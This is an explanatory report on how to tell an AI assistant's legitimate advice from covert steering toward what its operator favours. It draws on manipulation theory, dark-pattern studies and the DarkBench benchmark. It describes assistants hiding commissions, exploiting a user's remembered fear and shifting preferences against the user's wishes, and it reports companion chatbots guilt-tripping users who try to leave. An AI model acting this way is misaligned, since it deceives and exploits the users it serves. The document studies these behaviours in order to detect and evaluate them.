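# Telling legitimate advice from covert steering in long-running personal assistants

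## What is a long-running personal assistant, and who gains from its advice?

A long-running personal assistant is a program that runs on a large language model and serves the same person for months or years. It converses in ordinary language, remembers facts about the user between conversations, and uses them when they are relevant to a new request. The newest assistants also search the web, send messages and spend the user's money. People ask them which hotel to book or which insurer to switch to, and can rarely check the answer without doing the research they wanted the assistant to do. The company that runs the assistant may earn more from some answers than from others. How could anyone tell whether the assistant advises in the user's interest or covertly steers the user toward what the company prefers?

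### From conversation to purchase

Stored memory is the information about a user that an assistant keeps between conversations and uses in later ones. According to OpenAI's post *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory (April 2024) mostly saved a fact when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. In 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system on that process, with "multi-year time horizons" in mind.

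One of OpenAI's own examples shows how memory changes advice. A diver asks what to buy so that an underwater camera can control its flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT replies with a checklist of the kinds of parts that have to match. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and lights, and recommends one specific trigger, including its product number. The second reply is plainly more useful, but it gives the diver a single product instead of a set of criteria they could have taken to any shop.

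On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that carry out tasks in many steps instead of only answering questions. According to Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, the user gives a dot a goal and sets boundaries for what it may do alone. The dot then works in the background. In the Japanese edition of its launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI mentions connections to more than 4,000 apps and promises that a dot will learn more of the user's preferences and way of thinking the longer they work together. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. One everyday use OpenAI describes in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is noticing that an internet bill has risen and looking for a better deal before the user asks.

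Dots can also make purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced the payment feature on November 13 and put the weekly audience for ChatGPT as a whole, not Dots alone, at 1.2 billion people, many of whom use ChatGPT to compare products and decide what to buy. For now, the user reviews the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) noted that the eventual goal is for the agents to have more control.

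Meta launched its rival product, Muse, to a mass audience on September 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published at the launch, describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that by October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse and a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Muse reached the UK in late November, by which time it reportedly had 5.2 million daily users, up from 2.1 million in early October (The Media Leader, *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?*, 2026).

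### Who earns what

The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the company that runs the assistant and sets its instructions. OpenAI and Meta are both developer and operator for their own products, but a travel agency that pays to use a developer's model is only an operator. The user is the person who talks to the assistant. Advertisers and merchants may pay the operator to reach that user. An operator-favoured outcome is any choice or belief of the user's that benefits the operator. It may well be good for the user too, which is much of why the subject is difficult.

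Advertising is the oldest source of income here. It brought Meta $63.1 billion across all its products in the third quarter of 2026. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* recounts that OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to test advertisements in the unpaid version of ChatGPT, after Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity had already put them into assistants or AI search. In its European privacy policy, OpenAI names users of the Free and Go plans as the audience for advertisements, and adds that advertisers may send it information about people's purchases from them. Dots are available only on higher plans. The Schneier essay also warns about recommendations that aren't labelled as advertisements. When an assistant suggests an airline or a hotel chain, the user can't tell whether it suits them best or whether the company behind the assistant "gets a kickback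 for every mention".

A commission ties the operator's income to the sale. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, while most consumers use the agent for free. If every merchant pays the same flat fee, the operator gains from any purchase but has no reason to prefer one shop to another. A percentage fee also gives it a reason to favor more expensive products. If only some merchants pay, the operator gains from sending people to them.

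Checkout inside the chat makes commissions easier to collect because the operator handles or at least observes the sale. It also makes some products more convenient to buy than others, regardless of how the assistant ranks them.

Subscriptions give the operator reasons to encourage upgrades and make leaving difficult, although they seem to create the fewest conflicts of interest because a user who gets bad advice can stop paying. Each answer also costs the operator money. OpenAI has called Dots "compute-heavy" and now routes some of their tasks to cheaper models, as Forlini reported. An operator can therefore save money by having the assistant search less or answer more quickly, even when no merchant is involved.

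The least visible of these interests is the time users spend with the assistant. More conversation gives an operator more room for advertisements and more information about the user, so the operator may profit from it whether or not it helps the user.

### Four places where the operator's interest can enter

Between the company's accounts and the sentence on the user's screen there are four places where an interest can get in:

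- Training. The developer adjusts the model by rewarding some replies over others. If sales or long conversations feed into the reward, the model can come to favour them with no written rule anywhere.
- Instructions. The operator places text ahead of the conversation that tells the model how to behave. Users normally never see it.
- The options retrieved. A search system collects and filters products, flights or articles before the model writes a word. The model can then describe every option accurately and still leave the user with a skewed choice.
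- What is remembered. Someone has to design the rules for which facts the assistant stores and which it brings back. A remembered weakness for expensive headphones leads to different advice than a remembered savings goal.

These places overlap. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that remembered details can shape the wording of a web search, so memory also affects which options the search returns. Retrieval is becoming more commercial too. Shipper (2026) reports in *Vibe Check* that the developer-built apps OpenAI announced alongside Dots come with automatic recommendations in conversations.

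Muse is a concrete case of filtered options. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file of shopping instructions that the company Profound says it pulled from Muse on September 25. Profound, whose software tracks how AI agents treat brands, gave the text to State of Brand, a newsroom covering brands, which published an analysis on October 8. The account of the rules therefore rests on one document from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, and Profound cautions that the file may have changed since.

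The first instruction in the file is to save the shopper money. Muse must then discard any product that does not match the request, does not look high quality, or costs far more or far less than is normal for its type. According to the file, it is "imperative" that the top five products in the ranking come from well-known merchants or websites. On the open web, Muse by default looks at no more than three merchants' sites and returns no more than ten products. It also searches Meta's own catalogue, and shoppers can buy only that catalogue's products inside the chat. Shoppers can't tell from the results whether a much cheaper product from an unknown shop was excluded.

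We can't tell from the file whether this is steering in Meta's favour, because each rule has an ordinary justification: famous merchants are less likely to be frauds, a suspiciously low price may mean a counterfeit, and visiting three sites is faster and cheaper than visiting thirty. Rijo points out that a department store merchandiser would make most of the same choices. Profound also ran 50 shopping prompts from one retail category through a single Muse account, a sample it calls small and exploratory. On a typical prompt, the catalogue returned about 60 products and the web search returned four, but Muse usually displayed four products from the web and two from the catalogue. That is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if Meta had written the rules to push its own catalogue.

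A restricted set of options does not by itself prove intent. Stronger evidence would be results that change with Meta's income, such as merchants rising in the ranking once they agree to pay the fee. The effect on the shopper is the same whatever the intent, because the unknown shop is missing from the options.

### Why months of use make the problem harder

After a few months, the assistant holds far more information about the user than a salesperson would. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected email. The details that help it fit advice to a person's budget and habits would equally help it choose the argument or moment most likely to produce a sale. The user sees only part of this information. According to OpenAI's help page, the memory summary may leave things out, and the sources listed under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it.

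The user also compares less. Someone trying a chatbot for the first time may well check its answer with a search engine, but after fifty good answers most people presumably stop checking. When an agent does the shopping, the user has no occasion to check at all. Osmonbekov notes that customers who let Muse browse for them give Meta more influence over which sellers they discover. Approving each purchase helps prevent unwanted spending, but the approval screen doesn't show the items the agent passed over.

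Steering can also be too slight for any one user to notice. Suppose a user makes 40 purchases a year through an assistant, and without steering 30% of them, or 12, would go to merchants that pay the operator. If the operator raises that share to 33%, the user makes about 13 such purchases. Chance alone moves the yearly count up or down by about three, so users couldn't spot the extra purchase from their own receipts. Across 10 million users, at $200 a purchase, the extra purchases come to more than $2 billion in sales.

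### Telling a push from chance

The same arithmetic is why most of the evidence on this subject comes from comparing groups of people or large numbers of replies. Researchers make these comparisons with a few basic tools.

A control group does not receive the treatment under study, so it shows what would have happened anyway. The choice of control group determines what a study can measure. Comparing users of a commission-earning assistant with people who have no assistant measures the effect of everything the assistant does, including giving good advice. Isolating the effect of the operator's interest requires a control group that uses the same assistant without the commission.

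Random assignment means using a coin flip, or its computer equivalent, to decide who goes into which group. Without it, the groups may differ from the start. Muse users spend over $200 per purchase on average, but Muse may not be the cause, since people who set up a shopping agent may already have been planning to buy something big. With random assignment and enough people, such differences tend to even out, so the difference in the groups' outcomes reflects the effect of the treatment plus some chance variation.

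A confidence interval expresses how large that chance variation could be. Suppose 1,000 people use the neutral assistant and 1,000 use the commission-earning one, each person makes one choice, and 30% and 33% pick the paying merchant. The difference is 3 percentage points (pp), the unit for the difference between two percentages. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +7 pp. The method used to compute it would capture the true difference in 95% of many repeated studies. Because this interval includes zero, the result is consistent with the commission having no effect. It is also consistent with a push of 6 pp, so it doesn't show that there was no steering. With 10,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to roughly 2 to 4 pp and no longer includes zero.

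Effect size makes it possible to compare results from studies that use different scales. The usual measure, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. If people rate a hotel chain from 0 to 100, the steered group averages 54, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 4/20, or 0.2. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2 the groups overlap almost entirely. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the steered group would rate the chain higher than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the steering had no effect.

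## What makes advice legitimate, and what makes steering covert?

Comparisons like these can show that an assistant changed what people chose, but not that it did anything wrong, because good advice changes choices too. Philosophers have mostly discussed the difference between legitimate advice and covert steering in terms of manipulation, and they disagree about what manipulation is.

### Hidden influence

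The most influential view treats manipulation as hidden influence, as Franklin, Tomei and Gorman note in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023). Its best-known defenders, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which are both open, in *Online Manipulation* (2019). A persuader offers reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to the other person, while a coercer removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases the person knows what is going on and can explain the decision afterwards, whereas someone under a hidden influence can't.

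Susser and colleagues test the idea with the example of a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, friends parade fine martinis in front of the person, who gives in. That isn't manipulation, because the temptation was in plain view. In another version, different friends know that the person worries about gaining weight, and they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person stays sober, which is the better decision by the person's own standards, but has still been the target of manipulation. On this account, hiddenness is the only necessary condition for manipulation, so an influence can be manipulative without causing harm or a bad decision. Manipulation works by exploiting a vulnerability, such as a fear or a common error of reasoning, and an influence is more worrying the more closely it targets one individual.

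The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that it is too hard to spell out exactly what has to be hidden. Must a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packs also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because people can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But suppose the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print them, hoping to drive smokers to drink. The same pictures would then be a hidden influence, because an assumption that people can usually rely on would be false. The example carries over quite well to assistants. Someone who asks for a hotel assumes that the ranking reflects the request, and a secret commission that changes the ranking makes that assumption false even if every word of the reply is true.

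One objection is that some manipulation is open. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the aim. Susser and colleagues reply that such pressure is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or resistible, in which case the target has simply acted on bad reasons. This preserves the definition, but it also means that an assistant that openly nagged its user every morning to renew a subscription would not be manipulative, though the user would surely have a complaint.

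Hidden influence can also be harmless. Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that many AI systems may already count as covert just because people don't understand how they work. A user who doesn't know why the cheapest flight came first isn't harmed. Susser and colleagues can exclude that case because they require that someone intended to hide the influence, but that requirement creates other problems when applied to an AI model.

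### Influence that damages reasoning

Rival accounts define manipulation by its effect on the target's thinking. In the simplest version, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Noggle shows that it is hard to decide what counts as bypassing reason. If it means what subliminal advertising supposedly does, almost nothing qualifies as manipulation, not even making people doubt their own judgment. If it means any influence that isn't rational, graphic warnings about texting while driving qualify, and so does dressing up for a job interview.

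Accounts of manipulation as trickery do better. In these accounts, the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or focus too much on something that matters little. The philosopher Claudia Mills described manipulators as offering bad reasons "disguised as good". This view still has trouble explaining manipulation that uses pressure without any trick. Noggle answers that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that giving in against one's better judgment is also a mistake.

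Michael Klenk's account of manipulation may suit software best. He argues that manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method shows those people good reasons. A model rewarded for completed sales could fit that description, since the reward would not depend on whether the reasons it gave were sound.

Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open. He adds that a distinguishing mark of manipulation is often that the target later feels justifiably betrayed.

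All these accounts have difficulty with filtered options, because someone can reason well about a list of hotels that leaves out the best one. Susser and colleagues accept that people can decide rationally while being manipulated, and this seems right for assistants.

### Whose intent?

Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries versions of a website and keeps whichever ones raise purchases. It could easily settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody intended that result. One could say that manipulation needs no intent, that this isn't manipulation, or that it is manipulation only in a looser sense. One could also hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects.

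Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four parts that an engineer might measure.

- Incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. More exactly, there must be a causal path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. If a developer rewards completed sales, the path goes from the reply to the user's opinion of an airline, then to the purchase and the reward.
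- Intent. Having an incentive doesn't mean acting on it. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts so as to keep its influence. This is a claim about patterns of behaviour and does not require a mind like a person's.
- Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, since the question itself may prompt a yes.
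- Harm. A common test asks whether the person would have been better off without the action. Someone then has to decide what would have happened otherwise and what counts as better off, and people with different politics will decide differently.

Each part causes problems whether a definition includes it or leaves it out. Without intent, for instance, a system that did something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions during training, would count as a manipulator. But nobody has agreed how to measure intent, so a definition that requires it is hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of their own.

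The task is narrower for a personal assistant because the party that might gain is known. Covert steering is influence toward an outcome the operator favours, when nobody discloses that influence to the user and the user's own interests do not explain it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. An evaluator can apply the definition without settling what the model intended, even when the user loses only five dollars. Its drawback is that it excludes open pressure, which has to be criticised on other grounds.

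Susser and colleagues point out that saying A manipulated B implies that the manipulation worked, so they prefer to assess practices that one should expect to work. Researchers who test models make a similar distinction between propensity, which is how often a model tries to manipulate people, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or choices move when it tries.

### Nudges, and whom they serve

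An operator's obvious defence is that some hotel has to come first on the list. The case for nudges rests on the same idea. A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any of them or much altering what they cost. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers by putting fruit at eye level.

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), Thaler and Sunstein observe that people often have no settled preference, so default rules, wording and starting points inevitably influence their choices. They therefore conclude that planners should steer people toward what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

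Noggle's article has a good reply to the claim that influence is unavoidable. Passengers on a packed subway car will bump into each other, but that doesn't make it acceptable for one of them to shove a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Hansen and Jespersen, in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013), likewise hold that deliberate intervention brings responsibilities. So even though the list must have some order, not every order is justified. To justify a particular one, Thaler and Sunstein have to appeal to their other premise, that the nudge serves the person nudged.

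An operator that ranks hotels by commission uses the technique without that premise. In a 2015 newspaper column that The Living Library reproduces in part, Thaler gave three rules for nudges: they should be transparent and never misleading, they should be easy to opt out of, and there should be good reason to believe they help the people they affect. An undisclosed commission ranking breaks the first rule. It technically follows the second, because users can scroll down, but they have no reason to think they should, and any benefit to them is accidental. Thaler thought that government teams had followed his rules, but in a passage quoted in Systemic Justice's *why rely on the nudged to nudge the nudgers to prevent evil* (2015), he saw "much more troubling behavior" among private companies.

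Most nudges are the same for everyone, like fruit placed at eye level, but an assistant with months of stored memory can choose a different nudge for each user.

The operator's gain is not wrong in itself, since the user may gain too. But Sunstein argues that manipulation is more objectionable the more self-interested the manipulator's motives are.

### Four questions and a flight to Lisbon

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the philosopher Anne Barnhill has suggested that much practical work doesn't need an agreed definition of manipulation. It is enough to identify the feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. An evaluator of assistants can do this with four questions. Would the advice change if the operator's interest changed? Is that interest disclosed? Do the reasons given support the advice? Would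 the user endorse the influence if they learned of it?

For example, a user who must get to Lisbon for a sister's wedding might ask a travel assistant for a nonstop flight and say that price matters most. The assistant's operator earns 5% of the fare from its partner airline and nothing from any other. Four possible replies follow.

- The best-value reply. The partner's ticket costs $420 and the nearest rival's costs $480. The assistant recommends the partner because it is cheaper, and doesn't mention the commission.
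- The disclosed upsell. This time the rival's ticket costs $420 and the partner's $510. The assistant recommends the partner because its flight lands 20 minutes sooner, and says that the operator earns a commission from that airline. It doesn't mention the cheaper ticket.
- The undisclosed upsell. Prices and wording are the same, minus the sentence about the commission.
- The reply that uses a worry. Prices are again $420 and $510. Months ago the user told the assistant about missing a grandmother's funeral because of a cancelled flight. The assistant now says that the user can't risk that again and should book the partner. In fact the two airlines cancel equally rarely.

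On each $510 ticket the operator earns $25.50, and the user pays $90 more than necessary.

| Reply | Would it change if the rival paid the commission instead? | Interest disclosed? | Do the reasons support it? | Would the user endorse the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value | No | No | Yes | Very likely |
| Disclosed upsell | Yes | Yes | Hardly: $90 for 20 minutes | Some would |
| Undisclosed upsell | Yes | No | Hardly | Probably not |
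| Uses a worry | Yes | No | No | Almost certainly not |

By the definition above, the last two replies are covert steering. The disclosed upsell is open but poor advice. The best-value reply is legitimate, although it would be better if the assistant mentioned the commission.

Asking whether the advice would change if the commission did is the most direct test of whether the user's interests explain the reply, but it also takes the most work. The best-value reply and the undisclosed upsell can look much the same, since each recommends the partner without mentioning a commission. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the fares or, better, a second reply to the same request with the commission moved to another airline, as in the paired tests discussed later. This comparison still misses some steering, because if the search system removed the rival before passing the options to the model, changing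 the commission information given to the model makes no difference. The advice can also change for an innocent reason, for example if the airline that pays the commission gives the assistant's users a discount.

Disclosure is easier to check, but it can be true and still of little use. A user who reads the disclosed upsell learns that the operator gains, but not that a seat is available for $420. Some users will look for one, while others may take the admission as a sign of honesty. The best-value reply also fails this question, so silence about a commission can't prove steering.

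Checking the reasons requires facts from outside the conversation, such as cancellation rates. The check works well on the reply that uses a worry, but less well on selective truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. The check can also miss steering when two flights are equally good and the commission always decides between them. The assistant can give sound reasons for each recommendation, yet the partner gets all of those passengers. Bad reasons may also come from ordinary error. A model with out-of-date cancellation figures could send the same message about the funeral with no commission at stake.

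That message would be good advice if the partner cancelled 1% of its flights and the rival 5%. A thoughtful friend who remembered the funeral would bring it up too. The reply is wrong because the assistant used the user's fear to sell a ticket that did nothing about it, not because it used something the user had confided.

The question about endorsement comes from what Sunstein says about betrayal, and only the user can really answer it. Some people will resent any commission, even on the cheapest ticket, while others won't mind $90 because the assistant is free. Their answers also depend on how much the evaluator tells them. Someone who knows about the commission but not the cheaper seat may approve of a reply they would otherwise object to.

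### When the advice changes what the user wants

The discussion so far has assumed that the user's wants stay fixed, but they may change over months. A user who flies with the partner ten times may come to like it, and an assistant that faithfully serves the user's preferences will then recommend it. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants, which differs from influence on a single choice.

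Changing people's preferences isn't wrong in itself. Teachers do it, and so do friends who recommend books. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. Such software would be useless if it didn't change its students, and people can knowingly ask for that kind of influence. Researchers who study recommender systems have tried to separate the changes a system causes from those that people would have gone through anyway. But even if we know that the system caused a change, we don't yet know whether the person welcomes it.

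*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes learning people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, to find out which changes they would want. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a system that gave him the taste would be changing him in a direction he had chosen. People also care how a change comes about. They may welcome a change they set out to make but object to the same change if someone else caused it without their permission.

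Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For example, walking past a fast-food restaurant changes what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They suggest that a recommender could warn users how an item is likely to change them, much as film ratings warn about content. It could also show users what it has inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and ask whether it is right. Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking users directly. Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and a platform could ask after a change whether they approve of it.

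Suppose a user tells their personal assistant at the start that they want to spend less on travel. If a year of its recommendations then leads them to prefer business class, the assistant has shifted their preferences against their stated wish, even if they enjoyed every flight.

A user's approval after the fact is weaker evidence of good advice than it seems. Thaler and Sunstein's standard for a good nudge is that it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden accused them of switching between two readings of that phrase. Sunstein (2017) replied in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, granting that the phrase is somewhat ambiguous. The standard is clearest when people know beforehand what they want, or want help with self-control. It is less clear when they would be content with either of two outcomes, or when the nudge itself produces the later preference.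 A user steered to the partner airline may be glad of it but might have been just as glad of the rival, so asking for the user's approval can't show which airline the assistant should have recommended.

Asking beforehand avoids only some of this. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could influence users' meta-preferences and then satisfy them. The operator may also dislike the answer. If a user wants to spend less time with the assistant, for example, the company that runs it will be able to show them fewer advertisements.

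## What did research on dark patterns find about steering by design?

Long before AI assistants existed, many online shops designed their pages to get customers to overpay or to make leaving too much trouble, because they earned more that way. Researchers have counted these designs and measured how well they work, and more recently have looked for similar ones in chatbots.

### From a list of tricks to a taxonomy

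*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines a dark pattern as a design choice that benefits an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose something else. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 and collected examples on a website. One of his types is confirmshaming, which means wording a refusal so that users feel ashamed to choose it, as in "No thanks, I like paying full price". *Theorizing Deception* (2024) notes that many people, including Brignull, now say "deceptive design" instead.

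In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) analysed 118 examples of dark patterns that working designers had identified, and sorted the examples into five categories. Most of the definitions below follow *The dark side of UX Design*, the website of their research group, UXP2.

- Nagging: the service repeatedly pulls users away from what they are doing, for example with a pop-up that keeps asking to send notifications.
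- Obstruction: a task is harder than it needs to be. A membership might start with one click but end only with a phone call.
- Sneaking: the service hides, disguises or delays relevant information, such as a handling fee that appears on the last page of the checkout.
- Interface interference: the design favours some actions over others. A shop might grey out the refusal button so that it looks disabled.
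- Forced action: users must do something unrelated to get what they came for, such as creating an account just to look at the products.

The list of dark patterns has grown since. In *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) merged the competing taxonomies into one, which has 64 types according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD* (2025).

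Some of these patterns, such as nagging and confirmshaming, apply open pressure, since users can see that the design is trying to influence them. Mathur and colleagues therefore treat covertness as a property that only some dark patterns have. Their example of a covert design is the decoy, an extra option whose only purpose is to make another one look better. An assistant could easily do this by listing an overpriced third hotel next to the one that pays commission.

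### Counting dark patterns on 11,000 shopping sites

Until 2019, most evidence on dark patterns consisted of anecdotes and examples that users had sent in. Mathur and colleagues wanted to know how common dark patterns were. They began with a list of 361,102 popular websites, used a classifier to pick out the shops, and kept those in English. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, found product pages on 11,286 of these shops.

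A second crawler then picked a size or colour for each product, put it in the cart and went on to the checkout, but never paid. Along the way it saved every block of visible text, about 13 million blocks from 53,000 product pages. The researchers replaced all numbers with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 7 left" became the same text, and deleted duplicates. That left 1.3 million blocks, which an algorithm grouped by their wording into 10,277 clusters. One researcher scanned the clusters and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. The team then examined those, using screenshots and visits to the sites, and decided which were dark patterns.

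The team found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites it checked. The patterns were more common on popular sites. Low-stock messages (632) and countdown timers (393) made up more than half of the patterns found.

A low-stock message can be true, so the researchers looked for false claims by revisiting sites every four hours for five days. They found 157 timers that either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer stayed available. In total, they counted 234 deceptive patterns on 183 sites, including these timers, fake stock levels, fake notices of other people's purchases and similar cases. US and EU consumer law already forbids such deception. The team also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with notices of other customers' activity, two of which openly advertised the ability to fake orders.

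The 11% is a minimum. The method relied on text, so it missed most tricks that depend on colour or size. In a trial on 100 product pages, the crawler reached the checkout on only 66. It also skipped home pages and search results, and search results are where a shop would rank products by how much it earns from them. Even if the crawler had visited those pages, the method would have missed such a ranking because it contains no telltale words.

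### How well they work

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, used random assignment to test whether dark patterns change people's decisions, which a count of the patterns doesn't show. They offered American adults a data-protection plan of doubtful value. Participants believed their own money was at stake. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, nobody actually paid, and the researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

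The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the screen labelled acceptance as "recommended", and declining took several steps with wording that made refusal sound careless. In the aggressive version, people who tried to decline also had to sit through pages about identity theft, which a timer kept them from skipping, and then answer a confusing final question.

| Version | Accepted the plan | Difference from control |
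|---|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11.3% | |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 pp |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 pp |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance without provoking the strong backlash that the aggressive version did. A company that sees each customer once might accept that backlash in return for the extra sales. An operator that hopes to keep its users for years has more reason to choose the mild version, which would draw few complaints. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild patterns.

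In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well, while messages urging people to act now did not raise purchases. The more effective techniques were generally the rarer ones in the crawl by Mathur and colleagues, which found many timers and stock warnings but only nine trick questions and five cases of hidden costs. This may be partly because text crawlers are bad at finding what designers have hidden. Either way, the number of visible tricks on a site is a poor measure of how much the site changes what people buy.

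### Looking for dark patterns in language models

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, to measure how often language models show six kinds of dark pattern. They wrote example prompts by hand to provoke each kind, had language models generate more in the same style, and reviewed the results, ending up with 660 prompts. They collected one reply per prompt from each of 14 models, 9,240 replies in all. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged every reply.

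| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as a story usable as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
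| Brand bias | Making the developer's own products look better than competitors' | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's beliefs with even slight dishonesty | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't cover newer models.

These results do not mean that half of all replies steered users. The prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and some of that behaviour, such as writing a harmful story on request, benefits no operator. "Sneaking" has also changed its meaning, from a shop concealing a fee to a model distorting a summary, and a distorted summary may just be a poor one.

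Brand bias is the category closest to advice that favours the operator. Its rate ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. But it concerns the developer's own brand, whereas a shopping assistant's operator might earn from thousands of merchants. The Gemini judge was also more lenient about brand bias in its own model family than the other two judges were. Kran and colleagues had no access to the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and they tested models without search tools or a history with the user, so training was the only way a company's interest could have affected the replies.

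Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked people rather than models to judge chatbot replies. They dropped the requirement that a dark pattern be intentional, because it is often unclear whether a model's behaviour comes from a design decision or is an accident of training. They derived 11 dark patterns from earlier research and 482 reported incidents, and wrote a scenario for each. They then interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. For each scenario, participants read two replies to the same request, only one of which contained the pattern, and said whether either felt manipulative.

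Participants recognised some dark patterns much more often than others. Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed brand favouritism and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor, but only 19 objected to a needlessly long answer and 17 to excessive flattery. People tended to notice replies that broke a social norm or wasted their time, and to miss those that resembled ordinary politeness. One participant, for example, found it "heart-warming" when the assistant praised a user for stopping their medication.

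The score of 31 out of 34 for brand favouritism is probably close to the best that people could do, because the test made the manipulation easier to spot than it would be in real use. The user in that scenario asked what colour of light helps people fall asleep, and the manipulative reply added an unrequested list of products with prices, including a $129.99 lamp. Someone who asks which lamp to buy expects product names, so a list of them wouldn't seem out of place. Real users also don't see a clean reply next to the manipulative one, and nobody asks them whether something feels wrong.

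### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how common one dark pattern in chatbots is and how it affects people. It studied apps that offer friendship or romance, most of which benefit when users stay longer because they earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertisements. In the three sets of conversations the researchers examined, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of chats, which lets the app detect when they are about to leave.

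To see how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt, hints at something the user would miss and, in role-play, having the companion grab the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

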